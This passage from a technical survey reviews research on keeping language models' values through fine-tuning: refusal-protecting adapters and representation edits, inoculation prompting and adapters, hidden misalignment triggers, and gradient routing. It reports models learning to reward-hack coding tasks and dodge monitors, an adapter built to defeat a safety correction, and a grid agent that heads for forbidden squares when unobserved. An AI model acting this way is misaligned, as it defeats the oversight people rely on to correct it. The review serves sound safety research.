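The method also needs a separate translator for each base model, and somebody has to train the paired adapters first. A publisher who has the translator can design an adapter to defeat it. In one such test, the model answered 85.0% of harmful requests after correction, compared with 2.5% without the attack. The attack cancelled less than half of the correction to the weights but all of its effect on behaviour. It did leave a trace, because the altered weights pointed against the correction that NeWTral would have made, but the researchers did not build a detector.

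### Can a whole character survive?

All of these defences aim to preserve refusals. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) tested a broader set of values against training that directly rewards breaking them. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two are easy to measure because the original model didn't have those preferences.

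The model learned the rules in three stages, first from invented documents about its character, then from answers written with the constitution in view, and finally from reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether its answers followed the constitution. Three versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the rules, or none.

Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to oppose the character in two ways. One rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. Before this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests, and the models with a trained character did so for at most 1.4%. After 60 steps, the rates were 82% for the original model and 60% for those with a trained character, and by 120 steps they were about the same.

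Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers, but they still reached 65%. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the rise about as much, so the slowdown didn't come from that rule in particular.

The character did affect how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The character-trained models still referred to their rules, but interpreted them too narrowly to prevent harm.

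The other kind of training used programming tasks where the model could earn reward by cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat here too, and mixing in questions about the constitution didn't prevent it. On one of the two coding tests, monitoring models also caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

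More of the character survived in behaviour that training didn't reward. After learning to cheat at programming, these models still cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated writing tasks. After learning to answer the disguised harmful requests, they barely lied more than before on an honesty test, while the original model lied more. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the training didn't oppose it. The reasons given for the rules made little difference. Khursheed and colleagues tested only one model and trained each character once, so small differences between the constitutions may be due to chance.

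Every stage used a rank-32 adapter, and the opposing training started from the character-trained model. That description fits two set-ups. The researchers may have trained the same adapter further, so the new training could overwrite the weights that encoded the character. Or they may have merged that adapter into the model and trained a new one on top, so the new training overrode the character even though its weights stayed frozen. Only the second set-up would be evidence that freezing a value module fails to protect the values in it.

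## Can values be changed by editing hidden representations?

SaLoRA and the other defences against harmful fine-tuning control how a model's weights change. One can also leave every weight frozen and edit the activations as they pass through the network. Activations contain a lot of readable information, such as whether a request is harmful, so editing them might be a more direct way to change what a model does.

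### Representation fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues developed this idea in *ReFT*, which is short for representation fine-tuning. The developer picks a few layers and a few token positions, usually at the beginning and end of the prompt. Training then fits a small function that replaces the hidden representation h at those places, and the later layers work with the replacement. The main version, LoReFT, computes

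h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the edit can change. Rh gives the current coordinates of h in that subspace, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates. Rᵀ turns the difference between them into a vector with as many entries as h.

For example, let h = (2, 1) and R = (1, 0), so the current coordinate is 2. If Wh + b is 5, the difference is 3, Rᵀ turns this into (3, 0), and the result is (5, 1). The other coordinate stays at 1 whatever the values of W and b. A steering vector of (3, 0) would have the same effect here, but it would also add 3 to a coordinate that was already 5. LoReFT instead moves the coordinate to a target, which can depend on the input.

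LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA because it made fewer edits or used a lower rank. At the same rank, a single edit saves nothing, since a rank-1 edit of a 4,096-number vector has 8,193 trainable numbers, one more than a rank-1 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. It averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tests, against 74.7% for LoRA, but did worse on arithmetic (42.6% against 46.9%). Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because edits to the prompt's hidden representations lose influence as the answer gets longer, and arithmetic answers include written-out reasoning.

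These tests measure ability. The one closest to values used Llama-2-7B trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning. This comparison mostly measures instruction following, so it is weak evidence about whether the model became more honest.

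### Keeping edits away from refusal

Like adapters, edits to representations can weaken a model's refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained both kinds of module on only ten harmful examples, and attack success rose quickly with each. As training continued, harmful prompts activated the model's refusal directions less and less.

Their method, RefusalGuard, trains LoReFT edits with an added penalty. Before training, it finds a few directions at each edited layer that mediate refusal in the original model, and puts them into the columns of a matrix B. Training then minimises

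error on the training data + λ‖BBᵀ(h′ − h)‖²

RefusalGuard's penalty grows with the size of the part of each edit that lies inside the refusal subspace. This discourages movement within that subspace, whereas SaLoRA blocks all movement along the directions it protects.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the ten harmful examples. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are other safety methods that change a model's activations. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and all figures are percentages.

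| Method | Attack success | Answers rated most harmful | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 70.5 | 67 | 76.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0 | 34 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 12.0 | 28 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85 | 21 | 67.0 |

The attack success rate of 0.85% seems to understate how often RefusalGuard gives harmful answers. In these results the attack success and refusal rates always add up to 100%, so an answer apparently counts as safe whenever it contains a refusal. Yet about a fifth of RefusalGuard's answers received the highest harmfulness rating. The method reduced the number of answers with that rating by about two thirds, which is still the best result in the table.

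RefusalGuard scored 9 points lower than LoRA on GSM8K. The ten training examples contained no mathematics, so the gap didn't come from failing to learn it. Perhaps the penalty pushed the edits into directions that the model uses for mathematics. As in Safe LoRA's test on purely harmful data, deleting the edits would have worked at least as well.

### Blocking a concept during training

Hidden representations can also be edited only during training, as a constraint on it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced one such method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, they used interpretability tools to find directions for an unwanted concept, projected these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning, and then tested the model without the projection.

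If the columns of U are the unwanted directions, the projection replaces h with h − UUᵀh. While the projection is in place, strengthening the unwanted concept can't reduce the training error, so training doesn't push the model to strengthen it. When models were trained on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for programming and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

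In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a penalty instead of a projection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which made it misaligned, and compared its sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of 32 with the original model's. Of the more than 60,000 features, they tested the causal effects of those that had changed most. A feature passed if strengthening it made the original model misbehave and reversing it made the misaligned model behave better. They kept 20 features.

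They then trained the original model again, penalising any movement of these features in the harmful direction:

penalty = λ × average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The sign is reversed for features that weaken with misalignment. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of general questions. A very strong penalty lowered this to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the twentieth worked better, lowering misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any more incoherence than usual.

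Penalising the 20 features from financial advice also worked for six other datasets, including one that taught the model to write vulnerable code. On average, this removed 93% of the general misalignment. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model became 4% less likely to give the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Penalising random features, or just those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all. This transfer is surprising because Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code, but 20 features may cover more of what the datasets share than one averaged direction does.

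In an earlier experiment, however, steering a model away from its misalignment direction while it learned bad medical advice roughly doubled the misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* argues that blocking a direction helps when the bad character is a shortcut to learning something else, such as insecure code, and backfires when it is part of a solution spread over many directions. Consistent with this, misalignment in the paper's medical-advice model returned gradually as the researchers restored more directions of the weight update.

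That can't be the whole explanation, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty worked on bad health advice too. The kind of intervention is a more likely reason. Subtracting a vector throughout training weakens the trait, so training can compensate by strengthening it, and the extra strength remains once the subtraction stops. A penalty doesn't weaken the trait in this way, so training has nothing to compensate for. But nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and data to test this. The doubling occurred under full fine-tuning of a Qwen model, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained LoRA adapters.

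### Steering towards chosen values

Few of these methods deal with anything broader than refusal or general bad behaviour. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 values, including benevolence, tradition, individualism, utilitarianism, Ubuntu, fairness and honour. It learns a steering vector for each value from pairs of texts that differ only in their stance towards that value, without fine-tuning the language model.

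For each question, a separate classifier scores how relevant each value is and picks six. The model then writes six answers, each steered towards one value, and another model combines them. The model writes them separately because applying several steering vectors to one answer makes it unstable and dilutes the values. For a dilemma about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, the classifier picked benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The reference list for that dilemma includes property rights and environmental protection, which none of the six clearly covers.

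On VITAL, a set of health dilemmas, VISPA raised the share of relevant values mentioned in the final answer from 20.8% to 35.9% with LLaMA2-7B as the combining model, and from 26.7% to 34.9% with ChatGPT. Role-play, which asks a model to play several characters and needs no access to activations, reached only 23.1% and 21.1% with these two models. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, role-play did better than VISPA, by 44.3% to 36.5%. Two volunteers compared the two methods' answers to 100 dilemmas and preferred VISPA's in 55% of cases and role-play's in 15%.

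Choosing the right values added little to coverage. LLaMA2-7B still reached 34.0% with six values picked at random, so most of the gain came from writing several steered answers. The choice mattered more for matching the spread of opinion in a human population, where the distance from the human answers (zero is a perfect match) was 0.279 with random values and 0.183 with chosen ones.

VISPA makes the model argue from an assigned value in each answer, without changing its dispositions for later questions. That suits a system meant to present several views, but it isn't evidence that steering can make a model reliably honest or fair.

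### Strength, fluency and removal

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that a steering vector is in effect a restricted rank-1 adapter, but in practice steering sometimes works better than an adapter. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compared LoRA with steering the query vectors that attention uses to decide which tokens to read. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, steering had a clearly stronger effect than LoRA for every number of training examples tried. LoRA also damaged other abilities more as the number of examples grew. The datasets were small, of the size normally used to build steering vectors.

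How well steering vectors can replace training also depends on the kind of training. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, steering vectors reproduced all of the gain from reinforcement learning in one video model, while an adapter of the same size reproduced about 70%. When the models had to learn from examples what a particular fictional person looks like, vectors reproduced only 68% to 83% of the gain, and the adapter reproduced more. If language models behave similarly, a vector may be enough to strengthen a disposition the model already has, but may work less well than an adapter for teaching it something new.

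Steering can badly harm a model's other abilities, depending on where it is applied. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared adding a vector at every token with adding one at four tokens of the prompt. Both methods were meant to make models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines use of the concept, relevance and fluency. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on a short version of GSM8K.

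| Method | Gemma-2-9B, steering | Gemma-2-9B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B, steering | Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 93.0 | – | 97.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.075 | 88.6 | 1.060 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 0.886 | 4.2 | 0.982 | 6.9 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.905 | 66.8 | 1.102 | 79.2 |

Adding the vector at every token almost eliminated the models' ability to do mathematics. Editing four tokens did much less damage and steered slightly better. On Gemma-2-9B, LoReFT scored 0.777 for steering, while a vector made by averaging and subtracting activations scored 0.322, so how a vector is trained also matters a lot. A concept like a bridge is a harsh test because it is irrelevant to a mathematics answer. A vector for honesty might interfere less, but these experiments didn't test values.

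A plain instruction in the prompt did well on both measures, but one reason to edit activations instead is to make the change harder for users to override. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the concept, the plain instruction held up worst and applying the vector at every token held up best. Editing only four tokens gave a better balance between resistance and ability, although its effect weakened on the two smaller models in prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

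Another way to limit the damage is to edit only when necessary. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a LoReFT edit by a gate between 0 and 1, much as *CLEAR* does with an adapter, to stop models from relying on misleading documents. Training pushes the gate toward zero when a document agrees with the model's own answer, or when the model can't answer without the document.

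A steering vector or a LoReFT edit is as easy to remove as a separate LoRA adapter. But developers often merge adapters into the weights to save computation, after which they need a copy of the adapter to subtract it. An edit that applies only at certain tokens can't be merged, so it stays separate but adds a little computation to every prompt. *First-Order Steering* (2026) turns a weight change into a steering vector, which could make a trained disposition easy to scale or remove. Easy removal is a weakness if the safe behaviour depends on the edit, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the edit out. Concept ablation and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty leave no separate module, so neither developers nor outside users can switch off their effects separately.

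### Does the edited subspace carry the concept?

A direction can control a behaviour well without representing the value it is named after. If the honest examples used to compute an honesty direction are also more cautious than the dishonest ones, the direction may mostly encode caution. Adding it would make answers sound more cautious, and a judge might score them as more honest.

Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid this by using pairs of texts that differed only in stance. They also found that random vectors did much worse and that three ways of estimating the directions gave correlated results. But they didn't test what the directions do inside the model, and they call the directions "operational approximations".

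LoReFT comes from a test designed for this problem, the interchange intervention. It runs the model on two inputs and copies only the part inside the subspace from one to the other:

b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Suppose b comes from a harmless prompt and s from a harmful one. If the subspace encodes whether a prompt is harmful, copying that part of s into b should make the model refuse the harmless prompt, and the opposite swap should make it answer the harmful one. The test should also include prompts that share features with harmful ones but are harmless, such as innocent questions with alarming wording. If copying from such a question also causes refusals, the subspace may encode the wording rather than the harm.

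A successful LoReFT edit is weaker evidence than a successful swap that the model already used the subspace for the behaviour. A swap inserts activations that the model produced, while LoReFT computes new ones and is trained to make them give the desired answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may work by creating new causal pathways, in which case the subspace can control the behaviour even though the model didn't use it for that purpose before.

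The misalignment direction plays a causal role in misaligned behaviour but accounts for only part of it. When *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* removed a model's own direction in the layers where this worked best, misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Adding a misalignment direction to a different model that shared only its pre-training with the first made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction.

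Even a set of features that passes tests in both directions may leave out some of the concept. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, and freezing the later layers didn't stop it. In a model where misalignment had returned, they replaced the layer 20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token. The misalignment disappeared, so the signal must still have passed through that layer, outside the 20 penalised features. They searched the layer again and found other features that could also control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

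## Can an adapter carry an unwanted trait during training and then be removed?

Penalties and projections are meant to stop training from strengthening a bad trait. A less intuitive approach is to add a temporary part that gives the model the trait during training, then remove that part afterward. The hope is that the permanent weights won't learn the trait if the temporary part already produces it.

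### Why the permanent weights learn less

Fine-tuning on examples usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for each token is

L = −log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to the right token t. The model computes its probabilities from a score z for every possible token. The gradient with respect to the right token's score is

∂L/∂z = p(t) − 1

Suppose t belongs to a harmful answer in the training data. A safe model might give it a probability of 0.1, so the error signal has a size of 0.9. If a temporary adapter has already raised the probability to 0.99, the size is 0.01. The gradient for each permanent weight depends on these signals, so the example's gradient is now roughly a ninetieth as large. The gradient from a mathematics example, which the adapter doesn't help with, stays about the same size. The relative sizes of the gradients matter more than their absolute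 sizes, because common training methods rescale small gradients.

### Security vectors

In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to protect Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their "security vectors" are a LoRA adapter trained on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They froze the adapter, left it attached while they fine-tuned the model's own weights on new data, and then switched it off.

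After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, 55% of the model's answers to harmful requests received the highest harmfulness rating, compared with none when the security vectors were used. The model could still learn other information, and it memorised all 100 profiles of invented people from a mixture of profiles and harmful examples. In another test, the training data told the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent". It adopted the name but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

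The adapter and the fine-tuning used harmful examples from the same collection, which probably made the task easier. The protection weakened when fine-tuning used five times the adapter's learning rate, although training a new adapter at the higher rate restored it.

In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in the gradients. In an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both harmful examples and mathematics problems pushed the weights against a direction associated with safety. In a version that no longer refused harmful requests, this push almost vanished, while the gradients from mathematics stayed about the same size. The small-error explanation predicts this result, but the researchers measured the push only in the layers where the contrast was clearest.

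Buffer-and-Reinforce is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. During training, one adapter suppresses refusals while another learns the customer's task. The company then discards the first adapter and merges in a safety adapter trained beforehand to restore refusals. A projection weakens the part of the safety adapter that overlaps with the customer's adapter. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers and the accuracy on GSM8K after training on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

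| Method | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Security vectors | 21.7 | 72.2 |
| Temporary adapter only | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Safety adapter only, no projection | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| Both, no projection | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| Both, with projection | 8.4 | 77.5 |

The safety adapter reduced harmful answers more than the temporary one did, but only the temporary one raised accuracy. The merge averages the two remaining adapters, which halves the customer's update, so some of the safety gain may come from weakening everything the model learned from the customer's data. The temporary adapter has to be thoroughly harmful to work. When Ham and colleagues trained it on only 100 examples, the full method left 20.8% of answers harmful. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and they warn that the company must keep the temporary adapter secure.

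### Prompts and steering vectors

The temporary part can also be an instruction, as in inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out afterwards, the model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, and the models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour.

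Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They trained a Qwen model on programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. The model later wrote more correct programs and hacked less when the training prompts had asked for hard-coded answers than when they had not.

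In four of five cases, instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training also worked better as inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The small-error explanation predicts this. The exception was the Qwen model, which had no instruction training. None of the instructions made it hack before training, yet they still worked, perhaps because it learned to follow them during training. Unexpectedly, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes.

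Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), uses a steering vector instead of an adapter. As Kaczér and colleagues describe it, the developer subtracts the model's average activations under a helpful prompt from those under an "evil" prompt, adds the resulting vector during fine-tuning, and stops adding it when training ends.

Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector forces training to move the weights away from the trait to compensate, as well as removing the reason to learn it. Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) supports this with an experiment that trained a Qwen model on its own answers. This should have taught the model nothing new, but preventative steering still reduced flattery and hallucination (making things up) from their original levels to about zero. This is the reverse of the earlier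 experiment in which steering away from misalignment during training made it worse.

Chen and Arditi also taught the model 1,000 new facts, which made it hallucinate more. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got 93% of the facts right. Steering the finished model until hallucination was back to its original level reduced accuracy on these facts to 37%, while preventative steering reduced it to 79%.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues got weaker suppression in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They trained three models on data that taught hallucination, and the models still scored at least 70% for hallucination even with the strongest steering. They added the vector at only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain the difference. The vector also affected refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered attack success on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4%,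 although hallucination was still at 77.3%. A vector for flattery raised attack success on a Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%. These are single runs, but they show that a vector named after one trait can change others.

### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt works poorly if the model can't follow it or refuses to. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, avoid this problem by training the unwanted trait into an adapter. Their method, developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has three stages:

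1. Train an inoculation adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait. This data can be about different subjects from the task.
2. Freeze that adapter, leave it attached, and train a new adapter on the task data, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

In one test, the task data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to be badly misaligned.

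In most of the tests, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the error at the start of training, as the small-error explanation requires. A frozen adapter of the same size with random weights had almost no effect on what the model learned. An adapter that carried an unrelated trait helped somewhat, but much less than the inoculation adapter. The unrelated adapter also weakened the wanted trait, which suggests the model had learned both traits partly in a form that worked only with that adapter attached.

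Two gated versions try to keep more of the wanted trait. In the simpler one, the inoculation adapter adds

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + c)

A and B are the adapter's frozen matrices, W and c are trainable, and σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the gate can weaken each of the adapter's directions separately at every token. All gates start at 0.5 and have a learning rate 30 times the task adapter's. The complementary version also multiplies the task adapter's directions by 1 − g(x), so the task adapter contributes less wherever the inoculation adapter contributes more. Both versions discard the gates after training.

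Riché and colleagues tested the methods in nine set-ups:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stating confidence | poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | citing academic sources | misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | technical terms | misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | misalignment from sports advice |
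| Qwen3-32B | advertising | misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | capital letters | hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, base model | capital letters | flattery |

On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The simpler gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary version kept about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed about as much as preventative steering. Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which blocks the unwanted direction instead of supplying it, did worse on average.

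The confidence intervals are too wide to rank the methods firmly, and results varied a lot between set-ups. Riché and colleagues chose the last three set-ups because they expected prompts to fail there, which favours the adapters. But in each of the four misalignment set-ups, they took the best of three attempts for prompting and preventative steering, while trying only one inoculation adapter.

The cipher shows most clearly what an adapter can do that a prompt can't. It shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The model couldn't write this cipher on request, so a prompt couldn't supply the skill during training. The model was instead trained on 50,000 enciphered answers with an adapter that carried the cipher. It learned to write ordinary French but didn't reliably learn the cipher, even though every French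 word in that training was enciphered.

### Hidden triggers

A trait that seems to be gone may return in certain contexts, called hidden triggers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) looked for these triggers after several treatments for emergent misalignment, mostly in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked the usual open-ended questions, first on their own and then with cues that resembled the training data.

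Mixing in harmless data hid a lot of misalignment. After training on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. In another experiment, fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient made up a fifth of the training data. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

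Interleaving++, the most successful defence in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, also mixes in harmless examples, so this casts some doubt on it. Dubiński and colleagues point out the similarity but didn't test Interleaving++.

Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving a misalignment rate of only 0.41% with the coding cue. Insecure code that users had requested for teaching had seemed not to cause misalignment, but training on it also created a trigger. When the question came with a similar note about teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

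An inoculation prompt can become a trigger for the unwanted trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 questions with an unusual formatting instruction, each with an answer that matched details of Hitler's life. When asked its name with that instruction, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when they put the prompt back after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some runs.

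Dubiński and colleagues explain that training can reduce error by changing the model's behaviour in general or only in contexts with certain cues. The treatments mostly prevent the general change but leave much of the cue-dependent change. A cue can therefore bring back broad misalignment, on subjects unrelated to the training data.

Triggers were weaker when the training was more like reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in GPT-4.1 11.6% of the time after it trained on its own answers and 21.6% after it trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the triggers. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Anthropic, where inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The weaker triggers may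 partly explain this result. However, Anthropic ran those tests without the inoculation prompt, so they wouldn't have shown whether it had become a trigger.

### Do inoculation adapters leave triggers?

Inoculation adapters should leave fewer triggers than inoculation prompting, because no prompt can recreate an adapter that has been removed. Riché and colleagues tested this in three set-ups, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the task data. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds could bring the unwanted trait back. The researchers found no new triggers after training with the plain inoculation adapter. The simpler gated version left some weak triggers in one set-up, and the complementary version left clear ones in two, though these were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

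Most of these test prompts imitate an instruction that the adapter-trained models never saw, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to inoculation prompting. Prompts about the subject of the task are a fairer test, as is an automated search that Riché and colleagues ran in two set-ups. Another model held 20 conversations with each trained model to look for prompts that caused harmful behaviour. The worst prompts it found did not make the models trained with the plain or simpler gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model. This is weak evidence, because a longer search might have found prompts that did.

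The model still showed the unwanted trait when asked for it directly, often more strongly than a model trained only on safe data. Riché and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning weakens refusals whichever method they use. That alone doesn't explain why safe data had a smaller effect, so the task adapter had probably learned something from the harmful examples.

They tested inoculation adapters only in training on worked examples. In reinforcement learning, an attached adapter would also change the attempts that the model learns from. If the adapter made the model cheat at nearly every task, the model would have few honest solutions to learn from. Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering with an evil vector during reinforcement learning could stop a model from learning its task at all.

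## Can gradient routing choose where a behaviour is learned?

An inoculation adapter has to learn the unwanted trait before main training, so the developer needs separate examples of that trait. Gradient routing skips this stage and trains the model on wanted and unwanted behaviour in the same run, but lets each training example change only certain parameters. If the unwanted behaviour is confined to one part of the network, the developer can delete that part afterwards.

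### How a gradient mask works

In ordinary training, every example can change every trainable weight. The program computes the gradients by working back from the error through the layers, and gradient routing multiplies each one by a mask value before any weight changes:

change in weight i = −η Σ mᵢ(z) gᵢ(z)

Here gᵢ(z) is the gradient for weight i on example z, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over a batch of examples. The mask mᵢ(z) is usually 1 or 0, depending on the example's label, and a mask of 0 prevents the example from changing that weight. The model still uses all its weights to produce its answer, including those the example can't change.

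Suppose a toy model shows a bad behaviour with strength u + v, where both weights start at 0 and the training data pushes the strength towards 1. Labelled examples of the behaviour can change only v, and they have raised it to 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1. Unlabelled examples change both weights equally, so training on them ends with u = 0.05 and v = 0.95. Deleting v then leaves a strength of 0.05. Without any labels, both weights would have ended at 0.5, and deleting v would have removed only half of the behaviour. Labelling some examples can therefore limit how much the unlabelled ones change u.

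### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. They applied the masks to activations, using

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where a is a layer's output and m is the mask. The function stop leaves the value of a unchanged but prevents gradients from passing through it. The value of x is therefore always a, but training can affect the layer through this output only when m isn't zero.

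To remove an ability, they expand the model with new neurons, route the relevant data to those neurons during training, and then ablate (delete) them. A few more training steps on other data repair some of the damage.

One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and aimed to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. These stories made up a fifth of the data. When only some of them were labelled, routing removed the ability more thoroughly than data filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains a new model on the rest. When all of them were labelled, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

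Cloud and colleagues call the effect on unlabelled data "absorption". Labelled examples create features in the new neurons, and those features also help to predict similar unlabelled examples, so the other neurons have less error to learn from. A comparison with DEMix, which uses a separate module for each kind of data, supports this explanation. DEMix activates only one module at a time, so unlabelled forest stories trained the ordinary module without help from the forest module. In DEMix, deleting the forest module removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

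A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, gave a less clear result. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on dangerous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and 20 training steps on two of the biology texts, the error was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. However, training on two repeated texts is a weak test of whether the model can relearn the biology.

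### An agent that someone watches only some of the time

The experiment closest to the problem of values used a simple agent on a five-by-five grid. An episode ended when the agent reached either of two squares, one marked with a diamond and the other with a ghost. Cloud and colleagues wanted the agent to go to the diamond. The training program could tell which of the two squares the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave differently without oversight.

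One version of the agent got a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other final square. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts without oversight.

The routed agent had two modules, one for each kind of square, and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the program could identify the square, it updated only the matching module and trained the gate to select it. Otherwise it updated everything as usual. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

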